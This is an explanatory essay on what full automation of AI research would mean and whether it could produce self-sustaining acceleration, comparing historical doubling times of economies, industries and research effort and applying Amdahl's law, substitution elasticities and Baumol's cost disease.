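# Full automation of AI research and the slow doubling of past sectors

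## What it means to automate AI research fully

AI research is the work of making better AI systems: thinking up ideas, testing them in experiments, writing code, gathering data, training models and evaluating the results. For most of the field's history, people did all of it. Full automation would mean that AI systems could do all of it instead, and some economists and AI researchers think this would change how fast the field can grow. Sectors of the economy and fields of research have usually taken years or decades to double because the people and capital they depend on increase slowly. After full automation, the field's main input would be the AI systems doing the research, which it could make and copy itself.

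In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that a fully automated research workforce would grow 100-fold over months or years at the current pace of efficiency improvements. They compare this with the number of researchers in the United States, which took seven decades to grow that much.

A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% annual growth and one year at 100%. A 100-fold increase is between six and seven doublings. The American research workforce grew 100-fold, doubling roughly every ten and a half years, or about 7% growth a year. An automated workforce that grew 100-fold in two years would double about every three and a half months.

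Algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls, already doubles far faster than an ordinary sector. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. But the field was also adding people and chips quickly. By the estimates they collect, staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the stock of chips 3.3-fold a year. Fast progress alone would therefore not make AI research an exception to the slow doubling of past sectors. It remains unclear whether progress could hold its pace, or speed up, once the field had to rely on inputs it produces itself.

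### How an AI model gets made

A researcher might suspect that a language model would reason better if its training text contained more worked mathematics. Coming up with the idea takes time and knowledge of earlier results, but almost no computing power. Testing it takes an experiment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts writing and debugging code and collecting datasets as part of designing one. This work requires engineers' time and training text. The text comes from the internet, from people who write it for the purpose and, increasingly, from other AI models. The team then trains one small model on the new mixture and another on the old one. Training uses chips, and larger experiments also need people who can spread the job over many machines and notice when it starts to fail. Somebody then has to interpret the difference between the two models,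 and that interpretation suggests the next experiment.

Ideas that survive go into the final training run, which produces the model the company will use or sell. This run can last three months or more. In later rounds of training, the model attempts mathematics or programming problems and learns from whether it solved them. Evaluation takes place at many points along the way and again before release. It requires test problems, computing power and graders, which are now often language models.

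*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, sorts these tasks by who usually does them. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and build datasets. The report places raising money, hiring staff and renting buildings outside the core of AI research, although laboratories need them to run. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* gives a more detailed list of over sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

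Companies use computing power for final training runs, for experiments, and for running AI workers, meaning models that write code or analyse results for the research staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments, defined as all training that did not feed directly into a public product. They found no public data on the share that goes to running AI workers. This gap matters because all three uses draw on the same chips, so a laboratory that runs more AI workers has fewer chips left for their experiments.

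Better AI can come from hardware or software. On the hardware side, developers can buy more chips, or chip designers can make better ones. GPT-3 was basically GPT-2 with more computing power, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Software covers everything else: the structure of the model, the training method, the data, and the "scaffolding" of tools and prompts around a finished model. Some software improvements raise efficiency, so the same chips can run more AI workers of the same quality, while others raise the capability of each worker. The two overlap in practice, since a company that learns to train a model with less computing power can use what it saves to train a more capable one.

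Most of the argument about full automation concerns software, because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, while an improved chip has to go through a manufacturing cycle that takes years. Forethought, a research group, therefore analyses a case in which AI systems do all the research and the quantity of hardware never changes. This isolates the feedback loop in software, but it leaves out a second source of growth, since companies would in practice keep buying chips.

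### What counts as full automation

AI research is fully automated when AI systems can do every task in the field at least as well and as cheaply as the people who do it now, with no human step required. A model that matched a good researcher but cost a hundred times the salary would not expand the research workforce. People may still observe the work, but it must be able to run from start to finish without waiting for them, whether because of a gap in the systems' ability, a company rule or a law.

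AI can be capable of doing AI research without companies handing the work over to it. Cunningham and colleagues use "automatability" for the case where AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost, but companies still employ people because adoption is slow or regulators insist. Forethought's definition, AI that can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company, also describes an ability. Toner and colleagues reserve "full automation" for an entire process that AI systems drive, which is closer to a description of how companies actually do the research.

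Automation of research is most often confused with a much weaker condition, in which AI writes most of the code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, while people kept an advantage in choosing goals. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's research and development. On the scale behind that figure, AI leads a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. A company could therefore reach 100% on this measure with people still supervising every task.

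Superintelligence is a far stronger condition than full automation of AI research. *AI 2027* defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Full automation only requires AI to match humans in one field, and a collection of specialised systems could do that. A company might automate all of its AI research with models that are poor at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

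*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's milestones for automation. At "adequacy", AI can just barely keep a sector producing without people. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise productivity. Full automation lies close to supremacy, because a laboratory whose AI does every task as well and as cheaply as its staff would lose very little if the staff left. Adequacy comes much earlier, and a headline about a model that built its successor unaided might describe only adequacy.

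A laboratory would not be fully automated if AI systems proposed the goals, did the work and checked it, but a committee of people had to approve each goal before work began. It would also fall short of the definition given by Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research. They divide the handover of research to AI into execution, review and decision-making, and call it complete only when people have no part in any of the three. Decision-making includes setting directions, which means choosing research questions and experiments, and authorising steps that would be severe or hard to reverse if wrong, such as an expensive training run or the deployment of a model. A committee that can veto goals still helps set directions, even if it never rules on a training run. The delay it causes depends on how often it meets, and would be small with one approval a year but large with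 approvals at every step. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. However long the delay, management could abolish the committee and make the laboratory fully automated immediately, without any advance in AI.

The other laboratory has AI do everything except choose research directions. Something close to this has happened on a small scale. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and closed 97% of the gap between a weak supervisor's results and the best attainable. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of it in a week. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

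If people choose the research directions because AI would choose worse ones, then AI still can't do one of the tasks in AI research as well as people can, and assigning it the task wouldn't change that. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an openly released mathematics and search model, also treats choosing directions as part of full automation. On its five-level scale, AI at level 4 works independently within objectives that people set, and only at level 5 does it find the objectives itself. Nine of the model's main contributors rated their own project on that scale. Running experiments reached level 4, while designing model architectures and learning algorithms was at level 2 and never got above 3.

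Anthropic answers that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, so progress could compound even if people always kept it. This prediction about speed may be right, but it doesn't affect whether the laboratory is fully automated. If AI would choose directions just as well and people simply keep the job, the laboratory is automatable, like the one with the committee. Outsiders will have trouble telling whether that is the case. Pistillo and colleagues propose tracking how much experiment compute AI agents may allocate at their own discretion, which is useful but measures only what the agents are permitted to do. Finding out whether they choose well would require comparing the results of their choices with the results of people's.

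### Recursive self-improvement

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. Everyone who uses it means that AI's capabilities feed back into AI's improvement in some way, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found three camps that disagree on which kinds of feedback qualify. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk are among those who apply the phrase to any such feedback. Others, such as the researcher Nathan Lambert, reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's June essay applies it only to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

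An older usage of "recursive self-improvement" is narrower in a different way. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in 2008 to mean a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. That meaning excludes a company full of AI researchers who train a new model from scratch. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

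These differences undermine most casual forecasts. Recursive self-improvement began years ago under the loosest definition, but had not begun under Anthropic's when the essay appeared. Jack Clark, who co-wrote that essay, has distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which productivity at the laboratories speeds up and compounds. Cunningham and colleagues gave up on "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and asked instead whether AI progress would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as human staff or chips.

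### Good's inference

The idea that automation leads straight to runaway growth goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

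Good's reasoning is sound as far as "could design better machines". That gives a version of automatability, though a generous one, since Good started from superintelligence. With "unquestionably", he then assumes several further steps. Someone has to let the machine do the designing. As Ord observes, the process also has to repeat, with each machine building the next. And each round has to bring enough improvement, soon enough, to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more. Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run, but the next doubling takes three times as much work. Each doubling will then take longer than the last, and progress will slow even though AI does every task. Good also left unspoken a premise that needs checking. David Chalmers stated it in a 2010 paper as the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring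 proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Full automation can therefore arrive without self-sustaining acceleration. The reverse is also possible in principle, because self-sustaining acceleration is defined with the number of human researchers held constant, not at zero. A fixed staff whose AI tools improved fast enough would meet that definition.

Chan, Winter and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less. They hold that a software-driven explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration, but their definition seems slightly wider than that. If full automation replaced a few thousand researchers with the equivalent of millions, the one-off jump in speed might compress several years of progress into one before it faded. Self-sustaining acceleration can also fall well short of an explosion.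 A doubling time that fell slowly from twelve months to eleven and then to ten would count as self-sustaining acceleration, and so would a brief spurt that ended at a natural ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, so its efficiency can double only once.

They also define the explosion itself more strictly, as capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. In exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. If the first doubling instead takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, which meets the strict definition. But growth can also accelerate for ever without becoming infinite by any date, a possibility that Ord thinks recent models have neglected. If the doublings take a year, then half a year, then a third of a year, then a quarter,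 and so on, the first hundred take just over five years, and the total time grows without limit as more doublings are added. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The usual view is that some limit would interrupt the process first, quite possibly after AI capabilities had grown by many orders of magnitude.

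## How fast sectors and research fields have doubled in the past

A sector can double in four ways, which seldom happen together. Its yearly output of goods or services can double, or the number of people working in it can. Its productivity doubles when each worker or acre produces twice as much. Its price-performance doubles when the same money buys twice as much of what the product does.

American factory output roughly doubled between 1979 and 2019, but factory employment fell by about a third, from 19.6 million people to under 13 million, so output per worker roughly tripled. The gap between measures is even wider for computer chips. Between 2000 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about seven times, while worldwide chip sales rose by only two-thirds, from about $200 billion to $336 billion. Chips could therefore be called the fastest sector in history based on transistor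 counts, or a fairly ordinary industry based on sales.

The argument about full automation depends on people and capital growing slowly, so the growth of workforces and research effort is the closest comparison. The fastest doublings are nearly all in price-performance and are the least relevant.

### Economies and farms

The American economy grew by about 3% a year after inflation between 1950 and 2019, according to the national accounts, doubling about every 23 years. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year from 1978 to 2010, according to official figures, doubling every seven years. Few large countries have grown that fast for that long, and China did so partly by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere and moving farm workers into factories.

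Countries at the technological frontier grow more slowly because they have to invent new technology. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) estimates that labour-augmenting technology has grown by about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution, which means it doubles every 35 years. This technology lets one worker do what previously took several. According to the review, it determines how fast the economy grows. People invest part of what they produce, so capital grows along with output, but the number of workers does not. Since machines are poor substitutes for workers, adding machines alone raises output by less and less. Further growth then requires more workers or inventions that make each worker more productive.

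Farming has doubled even more slowly when measured by yield. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that American yields per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled in the 55 years from 1960 to 2015. During that period, seed companies and governments were spending far more on crop research than before.

### The rising cost of steady progress

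That crop result is one of many in the work of Bloom and colleagues, four economists who compared the pace of improvement in a range of fields with the research needed to sustain it. Their calculation starts from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a product by 5% a year, and two decades later 4,000 researchers improve it at the same rate. Research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old level. Many economic models had assumed that a constant number of researchers could sustain exponential growth indefinitely.

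Bloom and colleagues mostly measured research effort by dividing spending on research and development by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This measure includes spending on equipment as well as salaries. It also roughly adjusts for talent, because if a field expands by hiring weaker researchers at lower pay, its measured effort rises by less than its headcount.

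Chips are the paper's best-known case. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and it held fairly steadily from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, research effort at the main semiconductor firms and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep doubling transistor counts every two years. The 2020 journal version of the paper also reports an increase of more than 18-fold.

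The sector-wide increase in chip research is large under either a narrow or a broad definition, but its size depends on what counts as chip research. Weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors lowers the increase to 8-fold, while a broader count raises it to 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold increase, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects one company's rise.

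The pattern recurs across very different kinds of research:

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
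| Wheat yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Cancer deaths averted (effort = clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease deaths averted (effort = clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Sales of 149 listed companies | 1980–2015 | 14-fold | 40-fold |

For the economy as a whole, research output is measured as the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not account for. Because this growth slowed, research productivity fell by a larger factor than research effort rose. The economists estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. In practice, effort doubled about every 16 years.

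Medicine needed a different measure of output because its results do not grow exponentially. American life expectancy at birth has risen by a steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, and at that pace it would take more than four centuries to double. Annual drug approvals have shown very little trend since 1970, despite a ninefold rise in the industry's research effort. Bloom and colleagues therefore used the number of approvals as the output for drugs and the years of life saved as the output for diseases.

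A few results show research productivity rising instead of falling. For cotton, it rises by 1.3% a year when the research counted includes crop protection, such as pesticides, as well as seeds. Cancer research became more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards. The company data are the least convincing evidence, because a company's sales growth can slow when its market is saturated or a competitor arrives, even if its research is as productive as ever.

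Measurement errors could also distort the other cases, though not all in the same direction. Useful ideas from outside a field would make its research look more productive than it was, hiding some of any decline. Leaving out early research spending would exaggerate the decline, so the economists took care to include early chip makers such as Fairchild. They also assumed that, at any given moment, twice the research effort yields twice the ideas. Duplicated work would make the true return smaller, but even if the growth in effort is halved to allow for this, research productivity still falls in most fields. The blog Nintil points to a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, who applied the method outside the United States and found a similar pattern.

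"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" acknowledges that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. A doubling in 1971 added a couple of thousand transistors to a chip, while a doubling in 2014 added billions. Engineers in 2014 added far more transistors per researcher than those in 1971, but they produced fewer doublings per researcher. Doublings are the relevant measure for whether progress can keep its pace.

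Research effort, the closest measure in this record to the size of a research workforce, doubled every 16 years in the economy as a whole, about every ten years in chips and about every nine in corn seed. In the fastest cases, including cancer trials and the listed companies, it doubled about every eight years. Growth was slow because a new researcher needs about twenty years of schooling, and until schools train more researchers, a field can expand quickly only by hiring people away from other work.

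Chan and colleagues cite Bloom and colleagues for the claim that the American researcher population grew 100-fold in seven decades, but these figures do not support it. The source reports a 23-fold increase over roughly that span, and it measures spending divided by wages, not the number of researchers. The spending includes the creation of books, music and films. At the measured rate of 4.3% a year, growing 100-fold takes about 107 years. The correction helps the argument that the 100-fold figure was meant to support, since a workforce that grew 100-fold in a few years would be even further outside the historical range.

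### The fastest cases, and how they ended

Cotton was the standout industry of the Industrial Revolution. British mills used about 22 million pounds of raw cotton in 1787, 52 million in 1800 and 588 million in 1850, according to the standard historical series. By this measure, output doubled about every ten years until 1800 and about every fourteen from then to 1850, which is slower than China's whole economy grew after 1978. Productivity in spinning rose faster than output. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took roughly 2,000 hours of work on the early spinning mules of 1780 and about 300 by the mid-1790s, so output per hour doubled every five or six years.

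Demand and the supply of raw cotton both limited the cotton industry's growth. Once yarn was cheap, further cuts in the cost of spinning barely lowered the price of a shirt. The mills came to depend on foreign customers for more than half their sales. Their raw cotton came largely from the American South, where planters expanded the crop by clearing land and forcing more enslaved people to work it, a process that better spinning machines did not speed up.

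American aircraft production in the Second World War grew far faster. The government counted about 2,100 military aircraft produced in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944, a doubling every eleven months. These counts understate the growth because the average aircraft also became much heavier. Productivity improved as workers gained experience and car makers brought in mass production, but most of the increase in output came from adding people and plants. The industry employed well under 100,000 people in 1939 and about two million at its peak in 1943.

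Aircraft output could grow this fast because the government paid for factories and guaranteed orders, and because the Depression had left millions of people without work. The whole American economy nearly doubled in the same five years. By 1944 spare labour was scarce, and aircraft output rose by only about 12% that year. Orders stopped when the war ended, and in 1946 the industry delivered fewer than 2,000 military aircraft.

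Solar power has grown for longer. The world had about 40 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2010 and about 710 in 2020, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, so capacity doubled about every two and a half years. The inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell from around $100 per watt in 1976 to under 40 cents in 2019, halving about every five years. Helped by subsidies and a small starting base, capacity has therefore grown much faster than prices have fallen. By the end of 2024, capacity was close to 1,900 gigawatts, and the doubling time had lengthened to nearly three years. As solar's share rises, grid connections and the low value of extra power at midday constrain growth more.

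DNA sequencing had the steepest fall in price of any of these technologies. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in late 2007 and less than $8,000 four years later. During those four years the cost halved every five months, as laboratories made a one-time switch from a method that read a few DNA fragments at a time to machines that read millions at once. From 2011 to 2022 the cost fell to around $500, halving about every two years and eight months, slower than Moore's law.

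Most of these slowdowns came from limits on labour or demand, or from the exhaustion of a single technical advance. Capital also limits any sector that grows much faster than the economy around it. Suppose a sector uses 1% of an economy's output, and its needs double every year while the economy grows by 3%. After seven years it would need the whole economy. Falling prices can postpone that point, as they did for chips, because customers get more of the product without spending more. But a sector that grows mainly by absorbing money and people has to slow down well before that point.

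### AI before full automation

AI is already growing almost as fast as sectors have grown in wartime. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that the cumulative total had by then passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison.

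More recent figures suggest a slightly slower pace. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Quarterly sales add to the stock of chips, so the two can grow at different rates in any one year, but if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will settle at about the same rate. The 3.3 figure includes the surge of 2023, so it probably overstates the current pace. The sales data show signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations.

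Part of this growth comes from better chips rather than more chips. The computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months up to 2025, while their purchase cost doubled every 13 months. The number of chips in these machines and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. The number of chips therefore doubled about every 18 months, which is still very fast for a capital stock.

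Counting only one type of chip would make the growth look even more extreme. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100-class chips in the third quarter of 2022 and about 790,000 in the same quarter of 2024, an increase of roughly 130-fold in two years. But many buyers were switching from the older A100, whose sales fell from about 226,000 in the second quarter of 2022 to 15,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Total sales across all chips are therefore a fairer comparison with a sector such as cotton or aircraft.

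Leading AI companies have grown faster than the field as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The size of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Staff numbers at the leading companies doubled every eight to twelve months from 2023 to 2025. These counts cover all employees, and Cunningham and colleagues, who gathered them, warn that they may not track the number of researchers. OpenAI can also triple its staff by hiring from Google and from universities without tripling the world's supply of AI researchers. The AI research workforce as a whole has almost certainly grown more slowly than these figures suggest.

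Public estimates of revenue are less complete. Epoch AI calculated that the combined revenues of leading AI companies grew more than ninefold in 2023–2024, or about threefold a year, which means they doubled in less than eight months. Such growth lets companies pay for chips and staff out of sales and persuades investors to fund the rest.

### Where the claim of slow doubling holds

The table gathers these cases by the quantity that doubled. For prices, it gives the time in which the cost halved.

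| What doubled | Quantity | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Output | 1950–2019 | 23 years | US national accounts |
| US manufacturing | Output | 1979–2019 | About 40 years | US official statistics |
| Chinese economy | Output | 1978–2010 | 7 years | China's official figures |
| British cotton industry | Output | 1787–1800 | 10 years | Historical raw cotton series |
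| British cotton industry | Output | 1800–1850 | 14 years | Historical raw cotton series |
| US military aircraft | Output | 1939–1944 | 11 months | US wartime production counts |
| World solar capacity | Installed stock | 2010–2020 | About 2.5 years | International Renewable Energy Agency |
| US research effort | Workforce equivalent | 1930s–2000s | 16 years | Bloom and colleagues |
| Chip research effort | Workforce equivalent | 1971–2014 | 10 years | Bloom and colleagues |
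| Labour-augmenting technology, developed world | Productivity | Since the Industrial Revolution | 35 years | Trammell and Korinek |
| Yields of four US crops | Productivity | 1960–2015 | About 55 years | Bloom and colleagues |
| Transistors per chip | Product performance | 1971–2014 | 2 years | Bloom and colleagues |
| Solar panels per dollar | Price-performance | 1976–2019 | 5 years | Historical panel prices |
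| Genomes sequenced per dollar | Price-performance | 2007–2011 | 5 months | National Human Genome Research Institute |
| Genomes sequenced per dollar | Price-performance | 2011–2022 | 2.7 years | National Human Genome Research Institute |
| World stock of AI computing power | Capital | Since 2022 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power sold per quarter | Capital added | Since 2024 | 9 months | Epoch AI |
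| Staff of leading AI companies | Workforce | 2023–2025 | 8–12 months | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | Sales | 2023–2024 | Under 8 months | Epoch AI |

Sectors have not always doubled slowly. Price-performance has often doubled within a few years, and transistor counts doubled every two years for more than four decades. Output can double in under a year if a government pays for it and there are idle workers to hire.

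The claim that past sectors doubled slowly is much stronger for research effort over several decades. None of the fields that Bloom and colleagues measured doubled its effort much faster than every eight years, and most took longer. Moore's law fits this pattern, since keeping transistor counts on schedule took an 18-fold increase in effort. The output of whole economies and mature industries has also doubled slowly, usually taking from one decade to several. Even China, whose output doubled in seven years, needed a large stock of existing technology to draw on.

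How long a sector sustains fast growth matters as much as how fast it grows. Aircraft production kept up its pace for five years and genome sequencing for four. AI's figures cover a similar period, so they do not yet prove that AI can sustain a pace that other sectors could not. But a doubling time of less than a year is no longer a sign of full automation, since AI's capital, company staff and revenue were all doubling that fast while people still did most of the research.

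Those people and chips came largely from outside the field, as the workers and factories did for aircraft. Companies hired people trained by universities and other employers, and bought chips with revenue and investors' money. If AI systems could do the research, the supply of qualified people would no longer limit growth, but the companies would still need chips, electricity and money.

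## Why partial automation has not produced runaway growth

Machines have been taking over work from people for more than two centuries, and some have helped make better machines. Engineers drew microprocessor layouts largely by hand in the early 1970s, but by the 1990s they were designing chips with software that ran on earlier chips. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person kept growing by about 2% a year.

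*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) starts from a model by Joseph Zeira in which the long-run growth rate is g/(1 − a), where g is the growth rate of technology and a is the share of tasks that machines do. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that this share in American business was a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If technology improves by 1% a year, the model implies annual growth of 1.5% at the 1950 share and more than 5% at the 2023 share. Growth did not triple between those dates, so the model must leave something out.

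### The tasks left to people

The most important omission is that the remaining human tasks set the pace. Suppose AI takes over part of a research project that used to take 100 days. If s is the share of the work automated and k is how many times faster that share now runs, the whole project speeds up as follows:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when part of it runs on faster hardware. In the denominator, 1 − s is the time people still take and s/k is the time the machines take.

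| Share automated (s) | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |

If half of a project that takes people 100 days is automated, people still need 50 days for their part, however fast the AI is. At 90% they need ten days, and at 99% they need one. If the AI is 1,000 times faster than people, automating the first 99% makes the project 91 times faster, and automating the last 1% raises that to 1,000. The last 1% matters this much only because the AI is so fast. With AI just ten times faster than people, automating the last 1% raises the speed-up from 9.2 to 10.

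A feedback loop depends even more on that last step to full automation. Suppose each project produces a faster AI, which then works on the next project. In a fully automated field, doubling the AI's speed doubles the speed of research. If the field is 99% automated, the loop continues, but each doubling speeds up research by less than the one before. Doubling the AI's speed from 1,000 to 2,000 times the human level raises the overall speed-up from 91 to 95 times, and doubling it again raises the speed-up to 98 times.

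Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. An infinitely fast Claude would make such a session only 1.25 times faster, while removing the waits would make it five times faster. The effect on the company as a whole is smaller because staff run many sessions at once.

### When tasks can replace one another

The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks and that each result requires a fixed amount of each task, so extra work on one cannot make up for too little work on another. Real research is often more flexible. For example, a team with unlimited mathematical talent might do more theory and fewer experiments.

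Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when inputs cannot replace one another and rises as they become better replacements. Suppose theory and experiment each take half of a laboratory's budget, and AI makes theory 100 times more productive. The table shows how much faster research becomes if the laboratory can move money between the two.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up | Ceiling with infinitely good AI |
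|---|---|---|
| 0 (the formula above) | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| Perfect replacements | 100 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the tasks that AI does not improve always impose a ceiling. At one or above, there is no such ceiling, and partial automation can be enough for runaway growth. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, the elasticity is exactly one and machines do half the tasks in both production and research, but growth explodes if new ideas raise output strongly enough.

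The steadiness of past growth is evidence for a low elasticity. If machines could easily have substituted for researchers, accumulating machines would have produced explosive growth without any further automation, but it did not. More direct evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025), which cites Jones's earlier estimates with Mohammad Ahmadpoor across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. These imply an elasticity of about 0.5 in the median field. However, they are based on differences between the people on a team, and machines may combine with people in other ways.

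### How far AI could speed up research

In Benjamin Jones's model, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. His main example uses an elasticity of 0.5 and assumes that a third of research spending already goes to machines and other non-labour inputs, roughly the American share.

If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times faster. If they also became infinitely productive at a quarter of the tasks humans now do, research would go 4 times faster, and at 90% of those tasks, 225 times faster. The stricter formula gives 1.5, 2 and 15, the square roots of these figures, so the ceilings depend heavily on an elasticity that nobody has measured well for AI research.

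In this model, the share of research tasks that AI automates matters more than how well it does them. Jones finds that AI can't make research ten times faster, however capable it is, until it takes over about half of the human tasks. The machines have to become about 100 times more productive if 60% of the tasks are automated, but only 10 times more productive if 80% are.

Full automation removes the limit that human tasks place on the speed of research, but it does not by itself make research much faster. If machines in Jones's example took over every remaining task with only their present advantage over people, research would go just 2.25 times faster. If they only matched people's cost on each task, it would not go faster at all. A laboratory might therefore notice little change when it first fully automated its research. Each later improvement in the AI would then speed up all of that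 research.

Computers have already made some research tasks enormously faster. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up nearly as much, he explains, because people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, similarly transformed one step of drug design without greatly speeding up the rest.

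These examples are weaker evidence about fields that consist almost entirely of thinking. Benjamin Jones accepts that very capable AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, but expects far less in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are a large part of the work. AI research falls between these groups, because most of the work people do in it is cognitive but its experiments need chips.

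### Baumol's cost disease

A sector with fast productivity growth tends to lose its influence on overall growth. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that such sectors, including farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones expand. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose an economy spends half its income on factory goods and half on care, and people always want the two in the same proportion. Factories double their productivity every decade, while productivity in care stays the same. As factories need fewer workers, people move into care. Total output rises by a third in the first decade, a fifth in the second and a ninth in the third. Factory productivity is still doubling every decade, but after three decades factories account for only a ninth of spending, so further improvements there add little to total output.

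When an economy needs both computation and electricity, its growth ends up depending on the one that is hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues estimate that machine computation has become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War. Power stations have become only modestly more efficient and face physical limits on further gains.

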